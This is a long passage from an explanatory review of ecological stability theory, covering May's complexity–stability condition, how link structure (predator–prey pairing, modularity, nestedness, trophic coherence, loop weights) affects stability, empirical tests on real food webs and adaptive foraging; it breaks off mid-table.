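### How many kinds of stability are there?

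If all these measures rose and fell together, it would hardly matter which one an ecologist chose. Domínguez-García, Dakos and Kéfi (2019), in *Unveiling dimensions of stability in complex ecological networks*, simulated more than 10,000 food webs and calculated 27 measures for each. The measures fell into three main groups:

- the early response to a pulse, including reactivity
- the change in biomass after a press
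- the distance to a threshold, such as how much extra mortality the community can take before a species dies out

Return speed and variability were both in the third group. The average correlation between measures from different groups was only about 0.13, so you can't predict much about how a food web does on a measure in one group from how it does on a measure in another. Most of the correlations were positive, however, so there were few outright trade-offs.

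Sorting the 27 measures into three groups probably oversimplifies them. Together, one measure from each group accounted for only 52 to 59 percent of the variation in all 27. The simulations also left out invasions and communities whose populations cycle, and discarded any food web that lost more than a tenth of its species before its populations settled.

In the grassland experiment, most measures of stability were only weakly related, but there was a trade-off between resistance and recovery. Where a dry or wet season changed biomass or composition more, they also recovered more afterwards. This may be partly because the researchers calculated recovery as the deviation during the season divided by the deviation a year later, so a large initial deviation lowers resistance and raises recovery at the same time.

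*Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 217 marine food web models built from field data. Webs with more groups of organisms tended to have lower local stability. They also tended to have a smaller share of their possible links, which was associated with higher resistance and faster recovery in simulated disturbances. But overall, diversity was roughly neutral for resistance and recovery, so the benefit associated with a smaller share of links appears only when that effect is separated out.

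### Is the mathematical definition the right one?

Mathematical ecologists usually take their definition of stability from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who made the idea precise in 1892. An equilibrium is stable in Lyapunov's sense if a system that starts close enough to it stays close. May's local stability also requires the system to return to the equilibrium.

In *Methods and metaphors in community ecology* (1997), the philosopher Gregory Mikkelson objected to definitions like local stability and proposed distrusting any that settle an important empirical question a priori. Local stability requires every species to return to its equilibrium, which is harder for 50 species than for 10. If each species had an independent 95 percent chance of returning, all 10 would return 60 percent of the time and all 50 only 8 percent of the time. On this view, we should expect diversity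 to look destabilising under this definition, whatever happens in nature.

Justus (2008) replied in *Ecological and Lyapunov Stability* that whether stability becomes less likely with more species is an empirical question, since adding species stabilises some models. He also replied that a good definition may legitimately settle a question if the question was confused, as Einstein's definition of simultaneity did in physics.

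The first reply seems right, because species do not return independently. In May's model, a thousand self-regulating species with no links between them are just as stable as one, so the instability comes from the links and not merely from having more species that must return. Mikkelson's rule applies better to MacArthur's measure, which by definition increases with the number of links.

Justus rejects the Lyapunov definition for a different reason: it considers only disturbances that change abundances, whereas a drought also changes how fast species grow and how strongly they compete. May had made the same point in 1974, writing that nature does not disturb populations by "the stroke of a mathematician's pen". Justus gives the example of a Lotka–Volterra food web in which each predator's effect on its prey is equal in size and opposite in sign to the prey's effect on it. If the species also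 regulate themselves, the web can return from any change in abundances that leaves every species alive, yet a slight change in the strength of one interaction may make it unstable. Justus concludes that ecologists need a definition that covers both kinds of change, and that Lyapunov stability is at most a necessary part of it. Even that conclusion may be too strong if Lyapunov stability requires a return to a fixed equilibrium.

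Others would give up the general concept. Grimm and Wissel called the word "stability" on its own too ambiguous to be useful and proposed three terms in its place: constancy for staying essentially unchanged, resilience for returning after a disturbance, however slowly, and persistence for lasting through time. They also wanted every claim to specify the variable, the level of description, the reference state, the disturbance, and the scales of space and time. McCoy and Shrader-Frechette (1992), in *Community Ecology, Scale, and the Instability of the Stability Concept*, had already suggested using only specific terms such as persistence, resistance and variability, because the stability terms have nothing in common.

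Justus (2021), in *The Balance of Nature*, defends the concept against the charge that it is confused. The book treats stability as a combination of three properties, which have a definite meaning once one specifies the system and the state to compare it with. In practice, both sides ask for much the same statement of what is stable and against what. May's theorem and Elton's orchard case differ on both points, so neither could refute the other. The theorem is about the abundance of every species near one equilibrium after one small, brief disturbance, while the orchard case is about a single pest over several seasons after a lasting change in spraying.

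## Does it matter how the links are arranged and what kind they are?

It matters a great deal. With d = 1, σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1, May's condition limits a random community to 40 species. If every link joins a predator to its prey, the limit rises to about 300. If the two species in each linked pair either help each other or compete, it falls to about 15. All three communities have the same connectance and interaction strength and differ only in how the positive and negative effects pair up.

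May paired the effects in his model communities at random, drawing the effect of species 1 on species 2 independently of the effect of 2 on 1. When connectance (C) is low, most links therefore run only one way. At C = 0.1, one species affects the other without being affected in return in about 95 percent of linked pairs, whereas predators and their prey usually affect each other.

### Predators and prey

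The correlation ρ between the two effects in each pair is zero in May's communities, negative for predators and prey, and positive if the two effects have the same sign.

May's eigenvalues fill a disc that is as wide as it is tall because the products bᵢⱼbⱼᵢ average zero. For a predator and its prey the product is always negative, so the cloud of eigenvalues has to be taller than it is wide. In a large community it fills an ellipse with

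half-width = σ√(SC) (1 + ρ)

half-height = σ√(SC) (1 − ρ)

Only the real parts of the eigenvalues decide stability, so only the width matters, and the condition becomes

σ√(SC) (1 + ρ) < d

Allesina and Tang took the formula for the ellipse from physics and calculated ρ for different kinds of community. If the strengths follow a normal distribution, the average effect, ignoring its sign, is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The product of two such sizes averages 2σ²/π, so ρ is −2/π, or about −0.64, for predators and prey, and +0.64 for a mixture of competition and mutualism. This multiplies May's limit on √(SC) by π/(π − 2), or 2.75, in the first case and by π/(π + 2), or 0.61, in the second. The limit on the number of species is multiplied by the square of these factors, which is why it changes so much.

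In the earlier example of one predator and one prey, the real part of the eigenvalues stayed at −1 however strong the interaction was. Larger webs do have a limit because they contain loops through three or more species, and some of these amplify disturbances. The limit would disappear only if ρ were −1, with every predator's gain equal in size to its prey's loss. Allesina and Tang conclude that predator–prey webs can be arbitrarily large and still stable if the pairs are coupled tightly enough.

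They checked these limits by simulation. For d = 1, σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1, the last column gives the largest community for which at least half of 1,000 random matrices were stable:

| Community | Limit from the formula | Limit in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Mutualists only | 15 | 16 |
| Mixed competition and mutualism | 14 | 17 |
| Competitors only | 15 | 17 |
| Random | 40 | 50 |
| Food web, niche model | – | 149 |
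| Food web, cascade model | – | 298 |
| Predators and prey paired at random | 302 | 314 |

The first three rows differ more when the links are weaker. With σ = 0.25, the simulated limits are 41 species for mutualists, 58 for the mixture and 62 for competitors. Mutualists have the lowest limit because their average effect is positive, which creates the single outlying eigenvalue that grows in proportion to S.

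The two food web models are meant to arrange links realistically. In the cascade model, species are ranked and eat only those below them. In the niche model, each species eats everything within one range of ranks. Allesina and Tang found that both arrangements made webs less stable than pairing predators and prey at random, although ecologists had generally expected the opposite. In these webs, plants feed many species and eat none, while top predators do the reverse, and this gives a few eigenvalues very large imaginary parts. Since ρ fixes the average of u² − v², the other eigenvalues must spread out along the real axis to compensate.

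But this result depends on the positive and negative effects having the same average size. *Modularity and stability in ecological communities* (Grilli, Rogers and Allesina, 2016) cites the team's earlier work showing that the cascade arrangement makes webs more stable than random ones when the negative effects are larger on average. Larger negative effects seem closer to nature, because a predator turns only part of what it eats into more predators.

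### Modules

A community is modular if its species form groups that interact mostly among themselves, as fish near the surface of a lake and fish near the bottom might. May suggested in 1972 that modularity would make a community more likely to be stable. Using Gardner and Ashby's results, he compared two ways of linking 12 species at 15 percent connectance. The community was almost never stable when the links were placed at random among all 12 species, but it was stable 35 percent of the time when the species were divided into three separate blocks of four, each with 45 percent connectance.

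May's formula doesn't predict this difference, because SC is 1.8 both for the whole community (12 × 0.15) and for each block (4 × 0.45). The blocks do better because they are small. In a small system the change from stable to unstable is gradual, so a block of four can be past the limit and still have about a 70 percent chance of being stable. The chance that all three blocks are stable is then 0.7³, or roughly 35 percent. With blocks of several hundred species, this advantage would disappear.

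Grilli and colleagues studied how modularity affects stability in large communities. They divided 1,000 species into two groups and measured modularity by Q, the share of links that fall within groups minus the share expected by chance. When the groups were equal in size, modularity did not affect local stability if the average effect of one species on another was zero or positive, but moderately increased it if the average was negative, as it is when competition dominates. In a random matrix, some of the variation comes from whether a link is present at all, and concentrating links in denser blocks reduces this variation.

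Dividing a community into separate groups of unequal size makes it less likely to be stable. Suppose 100 species have a connectance of 0.1, so each has about ten incoming links. If we move all the links inside two separate groups of 20 and 80 species, and make both equally dense, connectance within each group is about 0.147 and a species in the larger group has nearly 12 incoming links. The larger group's disc of eigenvalues is therefore wider than the original community's, and the whole community is stable only if both groups are.

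The opposite arrangement, in which species interact only with members of the other group, was often much more harmful to stability. If the two groups compete, they can behave like the two strong competitors in the earlier example, with one group rising while the other falls. Networks with this arrangement can be more stable than random ones if the average effect is zero and most pairs are predators and prey, but Grilli and colleagues consider a zero average unrealistic. When they arranged who eats whom in a cascade, even the moderate benefit of modules almost disappeared.

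All this concerns local stability. Other researchers have found that modules help more species persist, and both findings can be true.

### Nested networks of plants and pollinators

Suppose one bee species visits clover, thyme and sage, a second visits clover and thyme, and a third visits only clover. This network is nested, meaning that the more specialised species interact with a subset of the partners of the less specialised ones. Ecologists have reported this pattern in many networks of plants and the animals that pollinate them or disperse their seeds.

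In 2009 Ugo Bastolla and colleagues calculated that nestedness lets more species coexist. Two plants may compete for light and water, but if they share pollinators, each also helps feed the insects that the other needs. Nested networks have a lot of this sharing, which offsets some of the competition. Bastolla's team also found that a nested network would emerge by itself if new species tended to join where they faced the least competition.

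*Stability of Ecological Communities and the Architecture of Mutualistic and Trophic Networks* (Thébault and Fontaine, 2010) compared mutualistic networks with feeding networks by simulating 7,200 of them. It measured the proportion of species that persisted and how fast the survivors returned to equilibrium. More species and more links improved both measures in mutualistic networks and worsened both in feeding networks. Nestedness sped up the return in mutualistic networks and reduced persistence in feeding networks. Modularity reduced persistence in mutualistic networks and sped up the return in feeding networks.

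Nestedness had an effect close to zero on the persistence of mutualistic communities in this study, although people often cite the study as evidence that nestedness helps these communities persist. Connectance had a total standardised effect of 0.47 on persistence, of which 0.43 came from the lower modularity of well-connected networks. The effect through their greater nestedness was slightly negative.

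Thébault and Fontaine then looked at 34 real pollination networks and 23 networks of plants and the insects that eat them. The pollination networks were more nested, as expected from the simulations, even after allowing for their higher connectance. The herbivore networks were more modular, but this may have been only because they had fewer links.

Allesina and Tang found that nestedness reduces local stability. In the simulations with σ = 0.5, unnested networks of plants and pollinators could have 17 species and remain stable, while nested ones could have only 9. Generalists, the species with many partners, cause this difference. A disturbance that increases every species' population increases theirs the most, and in a nested network they are also one another's partners.

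Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group measured. Bastolla's group counted how many species can coexist, whereas Allesina and Tang asked whether a community at equilibrium returns to it after a disturbance. In *On the structural stability of mutualistic systems*, Rohr, Saavedra and Bascompte (2014) studied feasibility by measuring how much species' growth rates can vary before a species dies out. They found that nestedness widens this range. They also argued that earlier studies had contradicted one another because they confused the size of the range with how close a particular community was to its edge.

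This can't be the whole explanation, because Thébault and Fontaine found that nestedness speeds up the return to equilibrium, which is close to what Allesina and Tang measured. But Thébault and Fontaine measured the speed of return only after the vulnerable species had died out, and they used abundances from their model. Allesina and Tang drew the community matrix directly and gave generalists links as strong as those of specialists.

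There is also some doubt about how nested real networks are. *Breaking the spell of nestedness* (2017) analyzed 167 mutualistic networks and concluded that the pattern follows from how many partners each species has. The great majority of the networks were not significantly more nested than expected from those numbers. Nestedness is still relevant to stability, because the harm that Allesina and Tang found comes from some species having many more partners than others. But the 2017 result makes it harder to argue that natural selection favored networks for being nested.

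Field evidence is limited. Magrach and Montoya (2024), in *Stability in plant–pollinator communities across organizational levels*, reviewed 71 studies, of which 35 relied on simulation and only five were experiments. More nested communities were generally more stable, though drought could still weaken them. Plants also interact with pollinators and herbivores at the same time. Sauve and colleagues reported in 2014 that nestedness and modularity have strong effects in pollination and herbivory networks separately, but not when the two are joined.

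### Tidy feeding levels

Ecologists place species on trophic levels. Plants are on level 1, and any other species is one level above the average level of what it eats. A herbivore is on level 2, an animal that eats only herbivores is on level 3, and an animal that eats one plant species and one herbivore species is on level 2.5.

Johnson, Domínguez-García and colleagues (2014), in *Trophic coherence determines food-web stability*, measured a food web's coherence, or how neatly it divides into levels. For each feeding link, they took the difference in level between predator and prey. These differences always average 1, and a higher standard deviation, q, means a less coherent web. In a chain of plant, herbivore and predator, both differences are 1, so q = 0 and the web is perfectly coherent. If the predator also eats the plant, the differences are 1, 0.5 and 1.5, and q is about 0.41.

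The same three species show why this matters. Johnson and colleagues assumed that every predator harms its prey with a strength of 1 and gains 0.2 in return, since most of the energy is lost. Without self-regulation, every eigenvalue of the simple chain has a real part of zero, so the slightest self-regulation makes the chain stable. If the predator also eats the plant, the largest eigenvalue is about 0.24, and the species need self-regulation stronger than that to be stable.

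The extra link creates two loops. In one, more plants feed more predators, which eat more herbivores, leaving still more plants. This loop amplifies a disturbance with a strength of 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2. In the other, more plants feed more herbivores, which feed more predators, which eat the plants. This loop dampens a disturbance, but with a strength of only 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.04, because energy is lost twice on the way up the food chain.

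Johnson and colleagues proved that a perfectly coherent web of any size is stable if all links have the same strength and the species have some self-regulation. One way to see this is to measure each level in a unit about 0.45 (√0.2) times the size of the unit used for the level below. Changing units doesn't change the eigenvalues, but it makes every predator's gain equal to its prey's loss, and in that case Allesina and Tang's limit disappears. If a predator feeds on several levels, no choice of units can balance all its links.

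They then calculated how much self-regulation each of 46 real food webs would need to be stable. The number of species explained 6 percent of the variation between webs, Allesina and Tang's formula for random predator–prey webs explained 23 percent, √(SC) explained 46 percent, and the untidiness q explained 60 percent. When they removed cannibalism, which is a form of self-regulation, q explained 80 percent.

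Johnson and colleagues varied the coherence of food webs in a model where new species choose prey from similar trophic levels. They let the number of links per species grow as the square root of the number of species. Less coherent webs became less stable as they grew, at about the rate May's theorem predicts, while sufficiently coherent ones became more stable. The researchers suggest that real webs are coherent because an animal adapted to eating one species can usually eat others on the same level, which often have similar traits, so coherence could arise without selection for stability.

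This is a good candidate for one of May's "devious strategies", but the figure of 80 percent overstates the evidence. Johnson and colleagues calculated the stability of these 46 webs rather than observing it, using the same diagrams of who eats whom that gave them q and the same strength for every link. The positive effect of size can also weaken or reverse when there is more biomass at the top of the web than at the bottom. Their results concern only local stability. *The connection between non-normality and trophic coherence in directed graphs* (2024) relates coherence to a kind of asymmetry in the network's matrix that can let disturbances grow before they fade, so a coherent web might be stable and still reactive.

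The marine food web models of Feng and colleagues, which include estimates of biomass and diet, give mixed support. Webs in which more matter and energy circulated in loops had lower local stability. But an index of omnivory, which rises when predators feed across several levels, was not significantly related to local stability, resistance or speed of recovery. One would expect a relationship if clearly separated feeding levels were as important as the 46 diagrams suggest.

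### Mixing different kinds of interaction

Real communities contain predators, competitors and mutualists together. In 2012 Akihiko Mougi and Michio Kondoh reported that communities with both mutualism and predation were more stable than communities with only one of them, and that adding species and links made the mixed communities more stable still. If true, this would have removed much of the conflict between May's theorem and the complex communities that persist in nature.

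Suweis, Grilli and Maritan (2013), in *Effects of Mixing Interaction Types on Ecological Community Stability*, traced both results to Mougi and Kondoh's assumption that each species has a fixed total effort to divide among its partners, so a species with more partners has weaker links. If the number of partners quadruples, σ falls to a quarter while √(SC) only doubles, which halves the left-hand side of May's condition. When Suweis and colleagues applied the same rule to communities with only one type of interaction, those also became more stable as complexity increased, so mixing was not the cause.

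The benefit of mixing came from giving each species a fixed amount of effort for mutualists and a separate fixed amount for prey. Each species therefore spent the same effort on mutualism whether mutualists made up 1 percent of the links or 99 percent. When species divided a single amount of effort between mutualists and prey, mixing no longer helped.

Suweis and colleagues also looked for fixed budgets in 21 real plant–pollinator networks and found that species with more partners had a higher total interaction strength. This counts against a fixed budget, but each link could still be weaker in species with many partners, since having more partners can raise the total anyway. Their theoretical objection is convincing, but the data don't establish how link strength changes with the number of partners, and May's limit depends heavily on that.

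Mixing can help for another reason when generations do not overlap, as in annual plants or pink salmon. Such populations change in steps, and Wang, Yang and Li (2025) point out in *Stability of complex communities* that a community is then stable only if all its eigenvalues lie inside a circle of radius 1 around zero. The height of the ellipse therefore matters as much as its width. When self-regulation is at its most favourable level, the ellipse is centred on zero. The earlier values of σ and C then give a limit of 40 species for a random mixture, whose eigenvalues fill a disc, but only about 15 for predators and prey, whose eigenvalues fill a taller ellipse.

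The reason is that predator and prey numbers oscillate in response to each other. In continuous time these oscillations fade, but if each species can adjust only once per generation, it overshoots, and the oscillations may grow. Too much self-regulation destabilises such populations in the same way. Wang and colleagues also found the random mixture most stable in simulations based on a network of mouse gut microbes, although they took only the pattern of links from the data and drew the link strengths at random.

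### What happens to the unstable ones?

Mutualism has performed poorly in every test of local stability so far. Rohr, Bersier and Arditi (2025) argue in *Will a large complex model ecosystem be viable?* that this is misleading, because a community that leaves its equilibrium may settle into another state. They generated 1,000 random Lotka–Volterra communities for each number of species, disturbed them slightly, and tracked every population.

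As May had predicted, communities with many species were almost never locally stable. Some species died out after the disturbance and others grew without limit, so the researchers set a maximum abundance for all populations. The communities then always settled, and the more species they started with, the more survived.

Positive effects were responsible, including the benefit that prey provide to predators. With only negative effects between species, no more than about 60 to 70 species survived, however many there were at first. With only positive effects, as in a purely mutualistic community, roughly half of the communities that were unstable by May's criterion kept all their species, while the other half lost nearly all of them.

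How far this result applies to nature depends on the maximum abundance set in the simulations. Each species could reach 1,000, about 600 times the average abundance at the original equilibrium, regardless of how abundant the others were. In a real forest, a plant that became 600 times as common would take light and space from its neighbours. The simulations show that local instability need not mean collapse, even in large random communities. They are weaker evidence that mutualism lets ever more species live together, because populations that grow explosively stop at their maximum without leaving less room for other species.

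## Do many weak links keep a food web stable?

Many weak links can keep a food web stable, and calculations based on measured food webs suggest that they do. But in large predator–prey webs with random link strengths, many weak links reduce stability.

The idea goes back to May's condition. For a given number of species, stability depends on σ²C, so a community with four times the connectance needs links half as strong. May therefore suggested that species with many links should have weak ones, a tendency that the ecologist Ramón Margalef had already noticed in nature.

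Ecologists have since measured link strengths in the field. In a review of the debate, McCann (2000) wrote that the early data showed unequivocally that most links are weak and a few are strong. The strong links can matter a great deal. When researchers removed a predatory starfish from a rocky shore, one species of mussel crowded out the other animals attached to the rock.

May's condition measures link strength by its typical value, σ, which doesn't capture this skewed pattern. Two webs can have the same σ even if all the links are moderate in one while most are tiny and a few are huge in the other. The condition doesn't distinguish between these webs, so any benefit from the skew needs a different explanation.

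### How a weak link can calm a strong one

In 1998 Kevin McCann, Alan Hastings and Gary Huxel proposed an explanation for how weak links could stabilize a food web. They used models in which each predator can eat only so much. Once prey are plentiful, the predators are full and each prey animal is safer, so the prey multiply until the predators catch up and eat too many. Unlike the predator and prey in the earlier Lotka–Volterra example, these can cycle forever even if the prey regulate themselves.

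A second prey species can reduce the swings in predator and prey numbers if it is a weaker competitor than the first and the predator eats it only lightly. When predators are abundant, the first prey declines and the second increases because it faces less competition. The predators then get part of their food from the second prey, which eases the pressure on the first while it is scarce. As the first prey recovers, it pushes the second back down and again becomes the predators' main food. The weak link reduces the swings by drawing energy away from the predator and the first prey, which would otherwise oscillate.

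A weak link to a top predator can also help stabilize a food web. If the predator eats a few of the consumers, their higher death rate makes them less likely to overshoot their food supply.

Stability in these models means that populations fluctuate less and stay further from zero, which is closer to Elton's concern than to May's. The experimental support is indirect. McCann reports that giving a predator more kinds of prey steadied most laboratory communities but destabilised one in which the added prey was especially good food. He counts this exception as evidence that strong links destabilise. That is reasonable, although he gave the explanation after the result was known. By 2002, no experiment seems to have demonstrated the mechanism itself.

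Weak links can also cancel one another's stabilizing effects. Kadoya and McCann (2015), in *Weak Interactions and Instability Cascades*, modeled a food chain in which a predator stabilized a consumer and its resource by eating a few of the consumers. When they added a top predator that ate a few of those predators, the consumer and its resource immediately began to oscillate again, with about the same period as they have on their own. Lightly harvesting the first predator had an even more abrupt effect, and a model with ten species behaved similarly. The swings were still no larger than in a web with none of these weak links. If real food webs work this way, fishing lightly for an uncommon species could destabilize others that nobody is catching.

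### How heavy is a loop?

Does the placement of weak links also matter for local stability, as May defined it? In 2002 Anje-Margriet Neutel, Johan Heesterbeek and Peter de Ruiter introduced a measure called loop weight to find out. A loop is a closed chain of effects that returns to the species where it began without passing through any other species twice. Its weight is the geometric mean of the strengths of its links, ignoring their signs. For three links of strengths a, b and c,

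loop weight = (abc)^(1/3)

Taking a mean makes it possible to compare loops of different lengths.

A hypothetical soil contains 100 units of bacteria, 10 units of nematodes that eat the bacteria, and 10 units of mites that eat both. Each year, a unit of nematodes eats 5 units of bacteria, and a unit of mites eats 5 units of bacteria and 0.5 units of nematodes. The mites eat fewer units of nematodes than of bacteria only because there are fewer to eat. These amounts are also the strengths of the harmful effects of eaters on their food. If a tenth of what an animal eats becomes new growth, each of the three helpful effects of food on its eater has a strength of 0.05.

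Like the earlier predator that ate both a plant and a herbivore, the mites create two loops of length three. The amplifying loop runs from mites to nematodes to bacteria and back to mites, with a weight of (0.5 × 5 × 0.05)^(1/3) = 0.5. The dampening loop runs the other way, with a weight of (5 × 0.05 × 0.05)^(1/3), or about 0.23.

Now swap the strengths of the mites' two feeding links, so that they eat many nematodes and few bacteria:

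| | Weight of amplifying loop | Weight of dampening loop | Self-regulation needed for stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original web | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Mites' links swapped | 1.08 | 0.11 | 0.92 |

The swapped web needs more than four times as much self-regulation as the original, although both have the same species, links and set of strengths. They also have the same pairs of effects, so May's condition and its elliptical version give the same result for both. In the original web, the amplifying loop includes the mites' weak effect on nematodes, which keeps the loop's weight low. After the swap, that loop contains two strong effects.

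The weight of the heaviest loop is only a rough guide to how much self-regulation a web needs. In the original web, the heaviest loop has a weight of 0.5, but the web needs self-regulation of only 0.2, partly because the loops between each predator and its prey dampen disturbances.

### Weak links in real soils

In 1981 Peter Yodzis showed that models built from recorded feeding relations, with plausible link strengths, were generally more stable than random ones, but the reason was unclear. *Energetics, Patterns of Interaction Strengths, and Stability in Real Ecosystems* (de Ruiter, Neutel and Moore, 1995) later suggested an explanation from food webs in native and agricultural soils. It found that predators strongly affected their prey near the bottom of the web, while prey strongly affected their predators near the top, and that this pattern followed from how energy moved through the web.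 McCann adds that most links in these webs had a negligible effect on the community, and that links carrying more food did not tend to have more influence.

The 2002 study examined the loops in seven soil webs. Predators typically affect their prey about a hundred times as strongly as the prey affect them, so a long loop can be very heavy if it contains several effects of predators on prey. In the real webs, such loops always included some weak effects. Shuffling the strengths at random, while keeping each predator–prey pair of effects together, made the long loops heavier and increased the self-regulation the webs needed.

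They traced the arrangement to the biomass pyramid, in which each feeding level tends to contain much less living matter than the one below. A predator that eats whatever it finds on two levels will eat mostly from the lower one, as the mites in the original example do. Its effect on the higher prey is therefore weak, and this weak effect is part of the amplifying loop.

The researchers then used 104 published descriptions of food webs from many environments. These recorded who ate whom but not how much, so the researchers assumed that biomass fell twentyfold at each level and that predators ate prey in proportion to their abundance. More complex webs had longer loops but needed about as much self-regulation as simple ones. When the researchers shuffled the link strengths, webs with longer loops were less stable. A roughly tenfold fall in biomass at each level was enough to produce the stabilising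 effect. Because the researchers assumed the biomass pyramids rather than measuring them, the results show that pyramids could stabilise webs of many shapes, but not that they do so in those 104 places.

Measured biomass gives better evidence. In *Reconciling complexity with stability in naturally assembling food webs* (2007), Neutel, Heesterbeek and colleagues compared dune soils, ranging from new to a century old, at two sites in the Netherlands. Older soils had more complex food webs. The weight of the heaviest loop of three or more species explained 94 percent of the variation in stability at one site and 87 percent at the other. A version of May's σ√(SC) explained only 44 and 3 percent, respectively.

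In 21 of the 32 webs, the heaviest loop of this kind consisted of bacteria, the nematodes that eat them and predatory nematodes. The results suggest that webs became less stable as top predators accumulated, then more stable when a new predator arrived and reduced the pressure on the levels below. Like the other soil studies, this one calculated stability from the same biomass and feeding estimates that determined the loop weights. The close fit shows which part of the calculation matters most, but nobody disturbed the soils to test whether they recovered as predicted.

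Biomass pyramids may not be the only reason link strengths in real food webs are arranged in a way that prevents heavy loops. Li et al. (2021) agree that the arrangement has this effect, but describe the biological mechanisms behind it as still unexplored.

### Why weak links can also destabilise

Allesina and Tang found instead that many weak links make large random predator–prey webs less stable. They kept S, C and σ fixed and changed only the distribution of link strengths. With σ fixed, adding weak links requires making the others stronger.

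In these webs, the two effects in each predator–prey pair have independent strengths. If most effects are weak, a strong effect of a predator on its prey usually comes with a weak effect in return, so the product of the two is small on average. This product determines how well the pair dampens disturbances. The correlation ρ moves towards zero, and the web loses some of its advantage over May's random communities.

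With the values used earlier (d = 1, σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1), their formula gives these limits:

| Distribution of strengths | Average strength | ρ | Limit on species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with relatively few weak links | 0.87σ | −0.75 | 640 |
| Normal | 0.80σ | −0.64 | 302 |
| Exponential, with mostly weak links | 0.71σ | −0.50 | 160 |

The same change stabilizes communities that mix competition and mutualism, because the product of the two effects amplifies disturbances in those communities. It makes no difference in May's random communities.

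This result assumes that predators and prey affect each other equally strongly on average. Gellner and McCann (2016), in *Consistent role of weak and strong interactions*, varied the relative strength of the two effects. When they were equal, stronger links always made the web more stable. When prey affected predators only 80 percent as strongly as predators affected prey, stronger links increased stability up to a point and then reduced it. The two effects no longer fully offset each other, while σ kept rising.

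The two results are compatible because Gellner and McCann let σ rise as the links became stronger, whereas Allesina and Tang held it constant. But in real webs, the effects of predator and prey on each other often differ by far more than 20 percent. If they differ a hundredfold, as in the soil webs, ρ stays close to zero whatever the distribution of strengths. The proportion of weak links would then have little effect on the stability of a large random web.

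A more basic limitation is that random webs have no arrangement of strong and weak links to study. Neutel and Thorne (2016), in *Beyond connectedness*, used 23 food webs from soils and Antarctic tundra to compare two ways of predicting stability. An extension of May's formula that includes the correlation within pairs explained none of the variation in stability. Comparing the total strength of three-link loops with that of two-link loops explained 87 percent.

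The mites' swapped links show that no formula based only on pairs can capture the effect of placement. Yet the loop measure explained only 38 percent of the variation when Neutel and Thorne shuffled the pairs within one of the webs, and almost none when they gave predators and prey random effects of equal average strength. The measure therefore seems to work because of features that real webs share. The data cover only webs of about 10 to 30 groups of organisms.

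Allesina and Tang thought that weak links and a realistic structure might together stabilise a food web, even though each destabilised it separately in their models. For example, a predator with many kinds of prey might affect each kind only weakly, as May had suggested.

### Does complexity make measured food webs less stable?

The largest test of May's prediction, *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues, 2016), used 116 food webs from seas, fresh waters and land. The webs came from Ecopath, a modelling system used mainly to manage fisheries. Each model combines estimates of biomass, diet, growth and consumption so that each group's gains and losses balance. The researchers converted these figures into community matrices and calculated how much self-regulation each web would need to be stable.

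The amount needed had no relation to species richness or connectance, and no significant relation to interaction strength. It rose slightly with May's combined measure, σ√(SC), which explained only 4 percent of the variation. The slope was 66 times as steep in randomised versions of the same webs. Similarly, *Interaction strengths in balanced carbon cycles* (Neutel and Thorne, 2014) found no relation between complexity and stability in soil and Antarctic webs.

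May's suggestion about weak links was partly right. In the 116 webs, σ tended to be lower where SC was higher (correlation −0.64). But this cannot explain why complexity made so little difference, because the randomised webs had the same S, C and σ as the originals.

To find the explanation, Jacquet and colleagues removed other features of the webs, separately and in combination. All the altered webs in this table also lost the tendency for strong links to occur near the bottom of the web. This loss made them less stable but did not by itself create a relation between complexity and stability.

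| Food webs | Slope of self-regulation needed against σ√(SC) | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.005 | 4% |
| Roles of predator and prey shuffled | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| Correlation within predator–prey pairs removed | 0.06 | 20% |
| Skewed strengths replaced by a normal distribution | 0.24 | 65% |
| Only the skewed strengths kept | 0.06 | 25% |
| None of these features kept | 0.33 | 66% |

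The high proportion of weak links had the largest effect. Removing it restored most of the decline in stability with complexity that May predicted. When it was the only non-random feature kept, the decline was still much less steep than in fully random webs. The distribution of link strengths was also more sharply peaked in webs with more species, which would help offset their greater complexity.

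Replacing the skewed strengths with a normal distribution made these webs less stable, whereas Allesina and Tang's formula predicts the reverse for large random webs. Jacquet and colleagues think this is probably because their webs had only 6 to 54 groups, while the formula is for very large ones. They found that two to five species were often responsible for the most extreme eigenvalues. If only a few links in a small web are strong, they may seldom connect to form a heavy loop, much as very sparse random networks can remain stable beyond May's limit.

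These tests also complicate the claim that the placement of weak links matters more than their number. Every change in placement reduced stability, but the distribution of link strengths had a larger effect.

Ecopath models often list fish by species but lump plankton and invertebrates into broad groups. The results were similar in the 37 most detailed models, and when the researchers varied the estimates of biomass, growth and consumption. The bigger limitation is that Ecopath contains no data on self-regulation. Adding self-regulation in proportion to each group's biomass did not change the result, but in nature it might be systematically stronger or weaker in complex webs. Stability could then rise or fall with complexity, even if the links between species contribute little to that change.

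## Does May's result survive when species can change what they eat?

May's result survives if we count only the feeding links that animals use, rather than all the links they could use. In simulations where predators switch to whichever prey is most rewarding, food webs with more possible links often keep more of their species. But most of those links are idle at any given time, so these webs are less complex in May's sense than they look. Switching can also cause further extinctions, because predators that turn to new prey after one species dies out may wipe out the new prey too.

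The models so far assume that predators have fixed preferences. Real predators often change their diet as prey become common or scarce, which ecologists call adaptive foraging. *Consequences of adaptive behaviour for the structure and dynamics of food webs* (Valdovinos, Ramos-Jiliberto and colleagues, 2010) cites evidence of it in plankton, insects, birds and small mammals.

### How switching protects scarce prey

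Michio Kondoh built this behaviour into a food web model in 2003. Kondoh and Ninomiya (2009), in *Food-chain length and adaptive foraging*, set out the equation. Let pⱼ be the share of a predator's hunting effort that goes to prey j. Then

dpⱼ/dt = G · pⱼ · (e·fⱼ·Xⱼ − average payoff)

Here Xⱼ is the biomass of prey j, fⱼ is how efficiently the predator catches it, and e is the fraction of food that becomes new growth. Their product is the predator's gain per unit of effort. The average gain weights each prey by the effort the predator spends on it. The predator shifts effort towards prey with above-average gains and away from the rest, at a speed set by the adaptation rate, G.

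Suppose a predator splits its effort equally between two prey that it catches equally well, with f = 1 and e = 0.15. Both normally have a biomass of 10, so each pays 1.5. Then a disease cuts the first prey to 2. It now pays 0.3 while the second still pays 1.5, for an average of 0.9. If the prey stayed at these levels, the share of effort spent on the scarce one would fall like this:

| Adaptation rate G | At first | After 10 units of time | After 100 |
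|---|---|---|---|
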